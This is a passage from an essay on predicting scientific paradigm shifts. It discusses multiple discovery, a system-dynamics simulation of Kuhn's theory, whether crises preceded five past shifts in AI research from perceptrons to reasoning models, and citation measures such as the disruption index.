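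How much the two arguments limit prediction therefore depends on how new the next paradigm is. If it combines existing ideas, as Verne's flying machines did, it can in principle be predicted, but if it needs a concept that nobody has, only its date and some of its general properties can be. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind it will be.

### Discoveries made more than once

The sociologist Robert Merton (1910–2003) collected evidence that discoveries depend less on individual inspiration than MacIntyre's story suggests. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In essays of the early 1960s, Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if the first publication had not stopped them. If he was right,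 the state of a field can make an idea likely no matter who works in it, and an observer who saw the ingredients coming together might predict that the idea would come soon.

One good reply to this is that the discoveries often look identical only afterwards. Historians commonly credit several people with discovering the conservation of energy in the 1840s. Kuhn concluded in a 1959 essay that they had not really said the same thing, but had produced various pieces of a theory that others soon put together. An observer in 1840 would have seen work on engines, batteries, heat and muscles, with no obvious sign that it was leading to one principle.

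Chance could also produce much of the pattern. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, two people for each of 184, three for each of 61 and four for each of 15. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The match is close, though other explanations might fit as well. In Price's picture, more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade, so repeated discovery doesn't show that any particular one was bound to happen. Price does assume that the discoveries are already there to be made, and to that extent he agrees with Merton.

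Multiple discovery is some evidence that a new idea will come, but poor evidence about when. Newton worked out his calculus about ten years before Leibniz did. The wheel is a more extreme example. People in Europe and western Asia were using wheeled vehicles by about 3000 BC, while people in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures about three thousand years later, apparently independently, and never built carts. Multiple discovery also doesn't weaken the argument about content, because the first person to see exactly where the ingredients lead is one of the discoverers.

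### A simulation of Kuhn's theory

A new idea must still gain acceptance, and whether it does may be path-dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of events and a small early difference can settle it. Researchers can look for this effect by rerunning a simulation, since they cannot rerun the sixteenth century to see whether Copernicus would succeed again.

*The Growth of Knowledge* (Sterman, 1982) presents a computer model of Kuhn's theory, built to test whether the causes Kuhn described could produce the cycle he described. Kuhn had explained the cycle in prose and offered no way to check this. Sterman's model dealt with one paradigm at a time. The political scientist Jason Wittenberg criticised it for leaving out competing paradigms, and the two then built a version with many. *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Sterman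 and Wittenberg, 1993) reports the results.

Their central assumption is that a paradigm resembles a metaphor, which works well at first and fails when people push it too far. "Humans are wolves" may suggest something useful about struggle or living in packs, but sooner or later it implies that humans have fur. Each simulated paradigm has a number of practitioners, a stock of puzzles they are working on, a stock of solved puzzles and a stock of anomalies. It also has a level of confidence, from 0 (everyone is sure that the paradigm is false) to 1 (everyone is sure that it is true). Finally, it has a fixed capability, C, which stands for how much it could ever explain. The difficulty of new puzzles, D, rises with the number already solved, SP:

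D = SP / C

A paradigm with a capability of 200 reaches a difficulty of 2 after 400 solved puzzles, and one with a capability of 800 reaches it after 1,600.

Four processes connect these quantities:

- Practitioners solve puzzles, and a puzzle that resists for long enough becomes an anomaly. Confident practitioners wait longer before they regard it as one.
- Confidence rises when practitioners solve puzzles quickly and falls when anomalies build up. It also depends on how the paradigm compares with its rivals. Near 0 or 1 it changes slowly, because committed people resist contrary evidence.
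- Practitioners leave paradigms with low confidence for more attractive ones. Large and confident paradigms attract the most, since they have more money, students and influence over careers.
- New paradigms appear at random, but the chance depends on what practitioners of the dominant paradigm are doing. An hour spent on anomalies is the most likely to produce one, and an hour of ordinary puzzle-solving the least.

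In the model, a new paradigm starts with five practitioners, a confidence of 0.5, hardly any solved puzzles and no anomalies. If it does well, solved puzzles raise confidence, higher confidence brings in practitioners, and more practitioners solve more puzzles. Confidence also keeps people from noticing anomalies. But the puzzles that remain are harder, so progress eventually slows and anomalies accumulate. Confidence then drops, which makes people quicker to notice anomalies, and so it drops further. The model represents a crisis as this same feedback working in reverse and destroying the paradigm.

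In one run, paradigm 14 appeared in year 566 and was in a period of normal science from about 620 to 830. A rival that appeared shortly before 750 vanished within a few years. Confidence in paradigm 14 began to fall around 780, although nearly everyone still belonged to it. By 850 it was in crisis, and its successor appeared about five years later. An observer counting adherents would have noticed nothing in 800, but one who could measure confidence would have had about 75 years' warning of the successor. The number of years means little, because nobody matched the model's years to the history of any real science. But confidence fell before adherents left, which is a reason to ask researchers what they believe as well as record which methods they use.

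### Which newcomers win

In the same run, paradigms 8 and 9 both appeared during the crisis of paradigm 5, with paradigm 8 appearing about four years earlier. Paradigm 9 could eventually have explained 13% more than paradigm 8, and between years 212 and 215 the two had equal numbers of practitioners. But people had been solving puzzles with paradigm 8 for longer, so confidence in it was slightly higher and it attracted slightly more of the people leaving paradigm 5. The difference grew until paradigm 8 dominated the field and paradigm 9 disappeared.

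To see whether this was typical, Sterman and Wittenberg pooled 57 runs of 2,000 years each. After they dropped the first and last five paradigms of every run, they had 1,026, of which 350 became dominant and 676 never did. They then fitted an equation that estimates a newcomer's chance of dominance from its capability, the confidence in the dominant paradigm at the newcomer's launch, and the number of other rivals it faced at that time. Confidence and the number of rivals had large effects, while that of capability was too small to distinguish from chance. For a newcomer of average capability, the equation gives these probabilities:

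| Confidence in the dominant paradigm at launch | No other rival | One other rival | Two other rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 89% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 65% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 9% | under 1% |

By comparison, at a confidence of 0.5 and with no other rival, raising a newcomer's capability from 200 to 800 increases its chance only from 87% to 91%. Sterman and Wittenberg conclude that competition eliminates strong and weak newcomers alike, and they reach the same conclusion in the version they later published in a journal, *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1999).

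Capability matters more for how long a winning paradigm lasts, though this also depends on the conditions in which it appeared. Paradigms that appeared while confidence in the old one was above 0.8 had to develop slowly with few practitioners, but those that survived usually went on to use their potential. Paradigms that appeared in a deep crisis, with confidence mostly below 0.4, gained members so fast that they ran into hard problems before their methods were settled, and many soon collapsed. If real fields behave like this, a shift that follows a severe crisis may be followed by another.

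Sterman and Wittenberg's figures are fairly encouraging for a forecaster, although they conclude that unobservable luck decides the fate of new theories. Their equation is wrong about 170 of the 1,026 paradigms, while always guessing that a newcomer would fail would be wrong about 350. The equation predicts that 250 paradigms will become dominant, and 215 of them do, but it misses another 135 that also become dominant. An observer could try to find out two of the three facts it uses, the mood of the field and the number of rivals. In the simulated world, circumstances are therefore a good guide to which paradigms win, and a much better one than merit. The test is generous, though, because Sterman and Wittenberg checked the equation against the same paradigms they had used to fit it, and they knew the level of confidence exactly.

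### How much to believe the simulation

A model like this can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a pattern. In Sterman's first version, Kuhn's cycle appeared without any outside trigger, such as a better theory introduced at a preset time. He said that this does not prove the theory, and other assumptions might produce the same cycle. The later model can also reveal consequences that are hard to see in prose, such as the short lives of paradigms born in a deep crisis. It cannot show that real sciences behave this way, because Sterman and Wittenberg did not fit it to any historical record. They admit they had to add conjectures that Kuhn might have rejected.

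Some of the results also follow closely from the model's assumptions. New paradigms appear more often in a crisis because the model makes work on anomalies their most likely source, so this result is not evidence that a crisis is a sign of a coming shift. The weak effect of capability has a similar explanation. A new paradigm has solved very few puzzles, and the difficulty equation then gives a value near zero whatever the paradigm's capability. After 40 solved puzzles, for instance, the difficulty is 0.2 with a capability of 200 and 0.05 with a capability of 800. A more capable new paradigm therefore has little chance to show its advantage before the competition is decided. In some of the pooled runs, all the paradigms also had the same capability, so it could not have affected which of them won.

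In real science, a new theory sometimes shows its merit immediately. General relativity explained the odd motion of Mercury in 1915, the year Einstein completed it. Path dependence should matter less in a field with accepted tests that anyone can run, because a better method may win there despite a bad start. It should matter more where a method needs years of investment before anyone can compare it fairly with the established one.

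Historians could in principle fit the same kind of equation to real sciences. They would need to estimate how confident each field was when a new approach appeared and how many rivals the approach had. Finding the failed approaches would be harder. Sterman and Wittenberg had a complete list of the 676 paradigms that never became dominant, but a real approach that five people try for a few years and then abandon may leave hardly any record.

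## Did crises come before the past paradigm shifts in AI?

AI research has changed its usual way of working several times since the 1950s, and someone had documented problems with the old approach before most of these changes. The five best-known changes are from early neural networks to symbolic AI, from expert systems to statistical learning, from hand-designed image features to deep learning, from recurrent networks to transformers, and from pre-training alone to reasoning models. The last two changed how deep neural networks were designed or trained, so they count as paradigm shifts only in the narrow sense of the term. Researchers had openly lost confidence in the old approach before the first two changes, but there is much less evidence of this before the other three.

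### From early neural networks to symbolic AI

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple images. *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a 400-pixel camera connected to a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. The rival approach, symbolic AI, relied on hand-written rules. The usual story is that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT ended the first period of neural network research with their book *Perceptrons* (1969), which proved that such machines could not do certain simple things. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book put a stop to them.

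The perceptron's problems were public well before 1969. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, used interviews and early papers to show that Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. The simplest perceptrons grouped images by how much they overlapped on the camera. Such a perceptron could learn to tell a square from a triangle, but might not recognise the same square on the other side of the picture. Rosenblatt was most baffled by how to separate a figure from its background and recognise relations, such as one shape being inside another.

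A very small example shows the most famous limit. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. If both weights are 1 and t is 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1. But no choice of weights and threshold will make it fire when exactly one input is 1, because that would require all of the following:

- It stays silent when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0.
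- It fires for either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t.
- It stays silent when both inputs are 1, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, and the last two requirements contradict each other.

A layer of units between the inputs and the output removes this limit. J. K. Hawkins explained this in a 1961 review, but added that nobody had found a general way to train the middle layer. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent years looking for one. Widrow told Olazaran that he could not imagine a way to do it. By the mid-1960s he had moved to adaptive filters and antennas, where his training rule for single layers worked very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also gave up neural networks.

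Symbolic AI was already about ten years old by then. Allen Newell, one of its founders, later judged that it had essentially become a distinct approach by 1965. That was three or four years after Hawkins and Rosenblatt described the problems, and four years before *Perceptrons*. A forecaster who waited for the book would have been too late to predict most of the shift.

Technical failure was only part of the cause. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA), had chosen to fund symbolic AI, whose leading laboratories also had the best access to computers. Rosenblatt kept working on a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak, but he had lost most of his grants by the time he died in 1971. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) retold the affair as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI, jealous of her sister's claim to ARPA's money, sends him and Minsky to kill the sister.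 He admitted that he and Minsky had proved much less than their readers believed.

The proofs in *Perceptrons* concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had only a pessimistic intuition about networks with more layers. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block correctly replied in 1970 that the abilities of such networks were still mostly unexplored. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, which makes it possible to train the middle layers. The early crisis could therefore have helped forecast that researchers would leave neural networks, but it was a poor guide to which approach would eventually do better.

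It is also doubtful that neural networks were ever the field's paradigm before symbolic AI. Newell remembered the early 1960s as a somewhat chaotic time when supporters of every approach attended the same conferences, which suggests that the field was acquiring its first paradigm rather than replacing one.

### From expert systems to statistical learning

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules, and a general program applies them to each case. To build one, engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced every mistake to the rules that caused it. Another of Haigh's columns, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known success, XCON, which started with 480 rules and worked out the configuration of computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company said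 that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

The weak point was writing the rules. According to Dhar, experts struggled to state what they knew, the rules handled uncertainty badly, and rules that made sense individually gave strange results when combined with many others. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that the systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and often solved only a small part of the job. A program that diagnosed diseases did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things. By 1989 Digital Equipment needed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, and few companies could afford that.

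Some researchers were worried while AI was still well funded. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at the main American AI conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale said there was deep unease among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. He described a worst case in which, five years later, the big government projects had failed, the start-ups had closed and researchers were renaming their projects to avoid the term AI. Some people called this scenario the "AI Winter". Roger Schank, also of Yale, said he did not much believe in expert systems and feared that too few people were still doing science.

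Much of McDermott's scenario came true. DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. But McDermott, who described the collapse most accurately, had said that he did not think the scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the same audience that government funding would probably continue. The panel is still good evidence that unease preceded the collapse.

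The panel's worries about inflated expectations gave little indication of what would replace hand-written rules. Part of the answer already existed at IBM, where a group under Fred Jelinek had worked on speech recognition since the 1970s without trying to encode how language works. Their program learned from a large collection of text how likely one word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. Much of the text came from about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed during an antitrust case. In 1984, the year of the panel, the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night per sentence. IBM did not regard this work as AI, so a forecaster who followed only AI laboratories could easily have missed it.

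In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which represent how strongly one fact should change our belief in another. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules for analysing the grammar of sentences. *The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm* (Shalizi, 2023) dates the new paradigm's formation to roughly 1985–2000, so it began to form before the old one collapsed.

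There were several possible successors in 1990. Case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding similar old ones, dominated that year's main American AI conference. Other researchers were building insect-like robots or programs that evolved solutions by recombining the most successful ones. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life as the three main approaches to AI, and did not give statistical learning its own category.

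An article in Communications of the ACM concludes that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ideas, which is close to Kuhn's account. But IBM had started working on speech recognition more than ten years earlier because it wanted new customers for its mainframes. Cheaper computers and larger datasets then made statistical methods practical. The crisis did not lead to the invention of these methods, though it probably hastened their acceptance within AI.

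### Trouble in the 1970s

There were similar signs of trouble in the 1970s, but symbolic AI survived. In 1973 the British government's research council published a damning report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and many histories call the following years the first AI winter. Senator agrees and dates the winter from the mid-1970s to 1980.

*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the field as a whole kept growing. The AI interest group of the main American computing society had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. The research council had commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, at Edinburgh. Haigh suggests that cuts may have hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote memoirs of the period.

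The crisis signals of the 1970s were a false alarm if the shift in question is the replacement of symbolic AI, which was still dominant ten years after the Lighthill report. They count as a success if smaller shifts within symbolic AI are included, because researchers did turn from general methods of reasoning to encoding specialist knowledge in expert systems. An official American committee condemned machine translation in a 1966 report and funding dried up, but this is harder to count as a success because IBM's statistical translation did not arrive until the late 1980s.

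### From hand-designed features to deep learning

Before 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs worked in two stages. First, a hand-designed procedure turned each picture into a list of features, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. Then an algorithm learned which features went with which objects. Dhar calls the first stage the bottleneck of machine learning at the time, because people had to translate the raw data into a form the machine could use.

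The annual ImageNet competition tested such programs on photographs from 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled training examples. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%, while the next-best team had 26.2%. AlexNet made about two-fifths fewer errors than its nearest rival, too large a margin for other researchers to ignore.

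There is some evidence of trouble before the shift. Ross Girshick and colleagues wrote in late 2013 that progress on a different test, locating objects in pictures, had been slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing methods. But they wrote this after the shift, in a paper that introduced a deep learning method. One of the most sweeping complaints from before the shift came from an outsider, Burfoot (2011), who argued in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, about a year and a half before AlexNet, that computer vision made little progress because it had no sound way of comparing theories. In early 2012 Yann LeCun, a long-standing advocate of neural networks, publicly withdrew a paper from a leading vision conference and complained that the reviewers had counted its use of learned features against it. The reviewers' attitude suggests that the mainstream was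 still confident.

The successor, neural networks, was already old by this time. LeCun and others had trained neural networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, and by 1996 a commercial machine used the method to read cheques. The new element was a larger supply of data and computing power. The ImageNet collection dated from 2009, and AlexNet's developers trained their network in under a week on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that perform many calculations at once. They wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would probably be enough to improve their results.

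Neural networks' success on neighbouring problems was an earlier and clearer sign of the coming shift in computer vision than discontent within the field was. In 2009 Hinton and two students took a neural network for speech recognition to Microsoft, and within months they matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2011 a neural network recognised traffic signs better than other programs and the average human did. An observer who followed this minority approach would have had up to three years' notice of the shift.

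### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. It was the usual neural network for language until 2017, when Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They objected that a recurrent network cannot process the tenth word until it has processed the ninth. This wastes hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once, especially when texts are long. They also pointed out that a signal from one word has to pass through every step in between to reach a distant word, which makes connections between the two harder to learn.

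For a text of n words, the comparison looks like this:

| | Recurrent layer | Transformer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must happen one after another | grows with n | fixed |
| Longest path between two words | grows with n | 1 |
| Amount of calculation | grows with n | grows with n² |

In a text of 50 words, a recurrent layer takes 50 steps in sequence, while a transformer layer makes 2,500 comparisons between pairs of words, which can all run at once. The transformer therefore needs more computation for very long texts but processes moderately long ones faster. The largest version in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 on the standard 100-point scale for English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems.

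It is hard to find a crisis before the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Google had moved its public translation service to recurrent networks only in late 2016, and reported about 60% fewer errors than with its previous system. Researchers had known since a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that recurrent networks struggle to learn connections between distant parts of a sequence, but they had found ways to reduce the problem. One was attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added to a recurrent translator in 2014 so that it could use any word of the original sentence at each step. The transformerulitmately relied on attention without a recurrent network.

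The shift from recurrent networks to transformers fits Constant's idea of a presumptive anomaly better than Kuhn's idea of crisis. A presumptive anomaly is a limit that theory predicts for a technology that still works well. Recurrent networks were improving, but their sequential design implied that they would make poor use of hardware that was becoming more parallel every year. Several groups saw this. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translator that was faster and more accurate than Google's recurrent one. It used convolutional networks, the type used for images. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that less sequential designs would win and still have expected the winner to be convolutional networks rather than transformers.

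### From pre-training alone to reasoning models

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict text. From 2020 to 2023, developers improved their models mainly by making this stage bigger. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the gains were shrinking. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued and that everyone was looking for the next thing. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that progress had hit a wall.

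OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports, so the episode was not a small Kuhnian crisis that reasoning models then resolved. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Disappointment with Orion could not have prompted the work on o1 either, because OpenAI finished Orion's first round of training only that September, according to Bloomberg.

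DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published the method. It started with an ordinary pre-trained model and trained it using reinforcement learning with automatic checks. In the purest version of the experiment, the score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other laboratories could copy the method, and reasoning models soon became the norm among leading systems. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and said it would be the company's last model that did not reason before answering.

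Some earlier signs were more useful than the November reports. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that developers might run out of high-quality text before 2026. This predicted shortage is another presumptive anomaly. In April 2023, seventeen months before o1-preview, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways. But this was one executive's remark, and OpenAI later released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Developers also kept using pre-training after the shift, since every reasoning model begins with it.

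### Crisis or opportunity

A shift follows a crisis if researchers first lose faith in the old approach and then look for something else. It follows an opportunity if something new, such as a cheaper chip or a larger dataset, lets a rival approach win while most researchers are still content with the old one. One test is whether the shift would probably have happened even if researchers had been satisfied with the old approach. AlexNet's margin of victory would have converted many researchers however they felt about their existing features. The transformer was better and faster to train than systems that had just been very successful. By contrast, it is hard to believe that so many researchers would have left neural networks in the 1960s if someone had found a way to train the middle layers.

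AI may be unusually open to paradigm shifts without a prior crisis because its researchers share so many tests. When two approaches are tested on the same photographs, supporters of the old one can see that the new one does better, even if they were still satisfied with the old one. In the 1960s and 1980s, researchers had fewer common tests and much less data, so funding and reputation counted for more.

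The signs a forecaster should watch depend on this distinction. Surveys of morale might have been informative in 1984, but in 2011 they would have been less useful than the price of computing, the size of public datasets and the results of minority approaches in neighbouring fields.

### Does Kuhn's scheme fit AI at all?

Dhar makes the most direct case that crises came before the past paradigm shifts in AI. In his account, each paradigm ran into a bottleneck that the next one removed. Machine learning removed the need to write rules, and deep learning removed much of the need to design features. Each period also had its own exemplars, the model solutions that Kuhn thought researchers learn from. These were first if-then rules, then patterns learned from labelled examples, then networks with many layers.

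Bottlenecks are hard to use for forecasting because they are easiest to recognise after somebody has removed them. Many computer vision specialists, for example, regarded designing features as a large part of their job. Dhar's latest paradigm, based on large pre-trained models, fits the pattern less well. He notes that a program trained to predict pneumonia in one hospital might not work in the next. This was a real limitation, but deep learning was flourishing when pre-trained models replaced such programs.

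In *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini relies more on exemplars, the success stories that teach newcomers what a good question and a good answer look like, than on crises. He examined the contents of AI's longest-running conference series and argued that the field's turn to data and machine learning replaced its exemplars. This version of Kuhn's theory fits the evidence better because exemplars can change without a crisis, but that also makes it less useful for forecasting.

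Burfoot argued in 2011 that AI had no paradigm. His evidence was the standard textbook, whose early chapters on search had nothing to do with its later ones on language and robots. In a mature science, the later chapters would build on the earlier ones. He also thought that AI researchers tended to choose questions to suit their favourite methods. Computer chess was an exception, since everyone agreed that a contribution was valuable if it made a program play better. His argument is much weaker now that researchers use transformers for text, images, speech and robots. But if Burfoot was right about 2011, deep learning is AI's first real paradigm, and the field's earlier history contains no full Kuhnian shifts to learn from.

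Burfoot also proposed that researchers judge theories of language by how far they can compress a large body of text, which is nearly the same as judging how well they predict it. A model that gives the next word a probability p can encode that word in about −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one. He imagined a small community on the margins of linguistics that worked only on compression, and predicted that its best theory would do dramatically better than existing methods at tasks such as translation. Large language models, which train on this same measure, have since done much of what he predicted, though he expected the theory to contain grammatical rules that researchers had worked out and tested, and he set no date.

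Not everyone who thought AI was in crisis reached this answer. In the early 1990s the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks also concluded that AI was too detached from the real world, and he proposed building simple robots that sense and move. His ideas contributed to the Roomba vacuum cleaner but did not become the dominant approach in AI.

Another objection is that AI is engineering. Dhar himself quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who called the field a science of the artificial, aimed at building something instead of describing nature. An engineering method can be replaced without being refuted if another does the job better or more cheaply. It may also survive as a component. According to Senator, database companies such as Oracle built rule-based processing into their products after expert systems had fallen out of fashion. Anomalies in Kuhn's sense are also hard to find in AI, since few of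 its methods come with a theory precise enough for a failure to contradict it.

This objection is partly right. Kuhn's account of why scientists lose confidence fits AI poorly, and Constant's account of technology often fits better. But engineers also learn from textbooks, compete for grants and inherit opinions about what is worth trying. The leading AI textbooks of the 1980s dealt only with symbolic methods, and one of them, by Elaine Rich, dismissed learning in random networks in two sentences. Kuhn explains that kind of exclusion well, and it is one reason approaches that later became dominant were marginal for so long.

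### The count

The table gives the wait from the clearest early complaint to the point at which the new approach broke through or became established.

| Shift | What was failing | Who said so beforehand | Did the successor exist? | Wait | Crisis or opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early neural networks to symbolic AI, by about 1965 | Nobody could train the middle layers | Hawkins in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 | Yes, for about ten years | 3–4 years | Crisis, reinforced by funding |
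| Expert systems to statistical learning, about 1988–1992 | Rules were costly to write and maintain | Schank and McDermott in 1984, though mostly about expectations | Yes, at IBM since the 1970s | 4–8 years | Crisis, with help from data and cheaper computers |
| Hand-designed features to deep learning, 2012 | Designing features was laborious, and progress on some tests was slow | Mainly outsiders and advocates of neural networks, in 2011–2012 | Yes, since the 1980s | Under 2 years | Opportunity |
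| Recurrent networks to transformers, 2017 | Training was sequential, and distant words were hard to connect | Specialists, from 1994 | In part: attention since 2014 | 3 years from the introduction of attention, 23 from the first complaint | Opportunity |
| Pre-training alone to reasoning models, 2024 | Larger models brought smaller gains | Altman in 2023; most press reports came after o1-preview | In part, in research on step-by-step answers | 17 months from Altman's remark | Mostly opportunity |

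By this count, two of the five shifts followed a felt crisis. If the five were independent draws from a larger population of shifts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 5% to 85%, which excludes few possible values. Counting the 2024 shift as one that followed a crisis would change the interval to about 15–95%. But the five shifts are not independent, since three of them are episodes in the rise of neural networks.

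In all five cases the successor already existed, at least in part, which is more encouraging for anyone hoping to predict the next one. But every period also had approaches that failed or have not yet succeeded. A forecaster learns very little from the existence of a rival without some way to pick the right one, and most of the popular candidates in 1990 were the wrong ones.

Hindsight affects which cases the table includes. All five rows start from a shift that is known to have happened, and the trouble of the 1970s has no row. Later success also changes what people remember. In a later article, Olazaran found that the official history of the perceptron dispute was rewritten after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Mitchell says in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand and discovered about a decade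 ago that training them works better. This summarizes the outcome fairly but leaves out the researchers who had switched to statistics by 1992.

The waits between the first complaint and the shift are the least reliable part of the table, because anyone who searches the years before a shift will find a complaint somewhere. At the 1984 panel, Schank recalled that a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. If the count starts with Charniak's warning, the wait for statistical learning is 14 to 18 years rather than four to eight.

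## Can publication data show a shift before it happens?

One way to avoid hindsight is to choose a measure in advance and apply it to every year, including years without a shift. Databases of publications make this possible. Kuhn wrote that a shift in the literature researchers cite "ought to be studied as a possible index to the occurrence of revolutions" (quoted in De Langhe, 2016, *Towards the discovery of scientific revolutions in scientometric data*). Researchers have since tried measures based on citations, links between concepts and the text of abstracts. Most of these detect a breakthrough only after it has happened, and most of the predictive ones forecast something other than a paradigm shift.

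De Langhe also described the citation patterns that a shift should produce. During normal science, researchers keep citing the same works together because those works define their shared questions. A paper that starts a new tradition should cite unusual combinations, and during a revolution researchers should cite the familiar combinations less often. De Langhe supported these predictions with a simulation but did not look for the patterns in real data.

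### The disruption index

The best-known citation measure is the disruption index, or CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed for patents and others later applied to scientific papers. If a paper changes its field, later researchers should cite it and stop citing the works it built on. If it only adds to an existing line of work, they should cite it together with those works.

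To compute the index for a paper, sort later papers into three groups:

- I is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- J is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- K is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then:

CD = (I − J) / (I + J + K)

It is +1 if all the later papers belong to the first group and −1 if they all belong to the second.

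Suppose a new paper cites two older works, and ten later papers cite at least one of the three. Five cite only the new paper, two cite it along with one of the older works, and three cite only the older works. The index is (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3, which is moderately disruptive. If the older works are famous and another 90 papers cite them without the new one, the index falls to 3 / 100 = 0.03, even though the new paper has as many citations as before. A breakthrough that builds on well-known work can therefore score close to zero.

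Researchers usually count the citations a paper receives in its first five years. *Synergy, not size* (2025) justifies this window by citing an earlier finding that scores are more stable when the window is at least that long. The five-year score for the 2017 transformer paper was therefore not available until 2022, when the transformer was already the usual design for language models. A shorter window would give an earlier but less reliable score, and it still would not be a forecast, because the index measures how researchers respond to a paper that already exists.

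Researchers also dispute whether the index measures disruption at all. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), objected that the index falls automatically as reference lists grow. An author who cites 50 works is more likely than one who cites 20 to include both a recent paper and one of its references, which adds to J. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that leaving K out of the formula doesn't remove the bias, because habits such as self-citation also add to J.

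Gaps in the data can instead push the index up. If a database has no references for a paper, J and K are both zero, and the paper scores +1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that the reported decline survives this problem. But a forecaster who saw a field's average score fall would still have to work out whether its research had become more conservative or its authors had started citing more papers.

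### Recognising a breakthrough early

Other citation measures aim to identify important papers sooner. Lathabai, Prabhakaran and Changat (2015) used one called the flow vergence gradient to find the pivotal papers of paradigm shifts in biotechnology. They calculated it for the citation links between papers and used it to trace the main paths through the literature. Prabhakaran, Lathabai, George and colleagues (2018), in *Towards prediction of paradigm shifts from scientific literature*, claimed that the measure can also predict shifts. They applied it to engineering papers on nanotechnology from 1989 to 2014, looked at the field again in 2017, and concluded that they had confirmed its predictive power.

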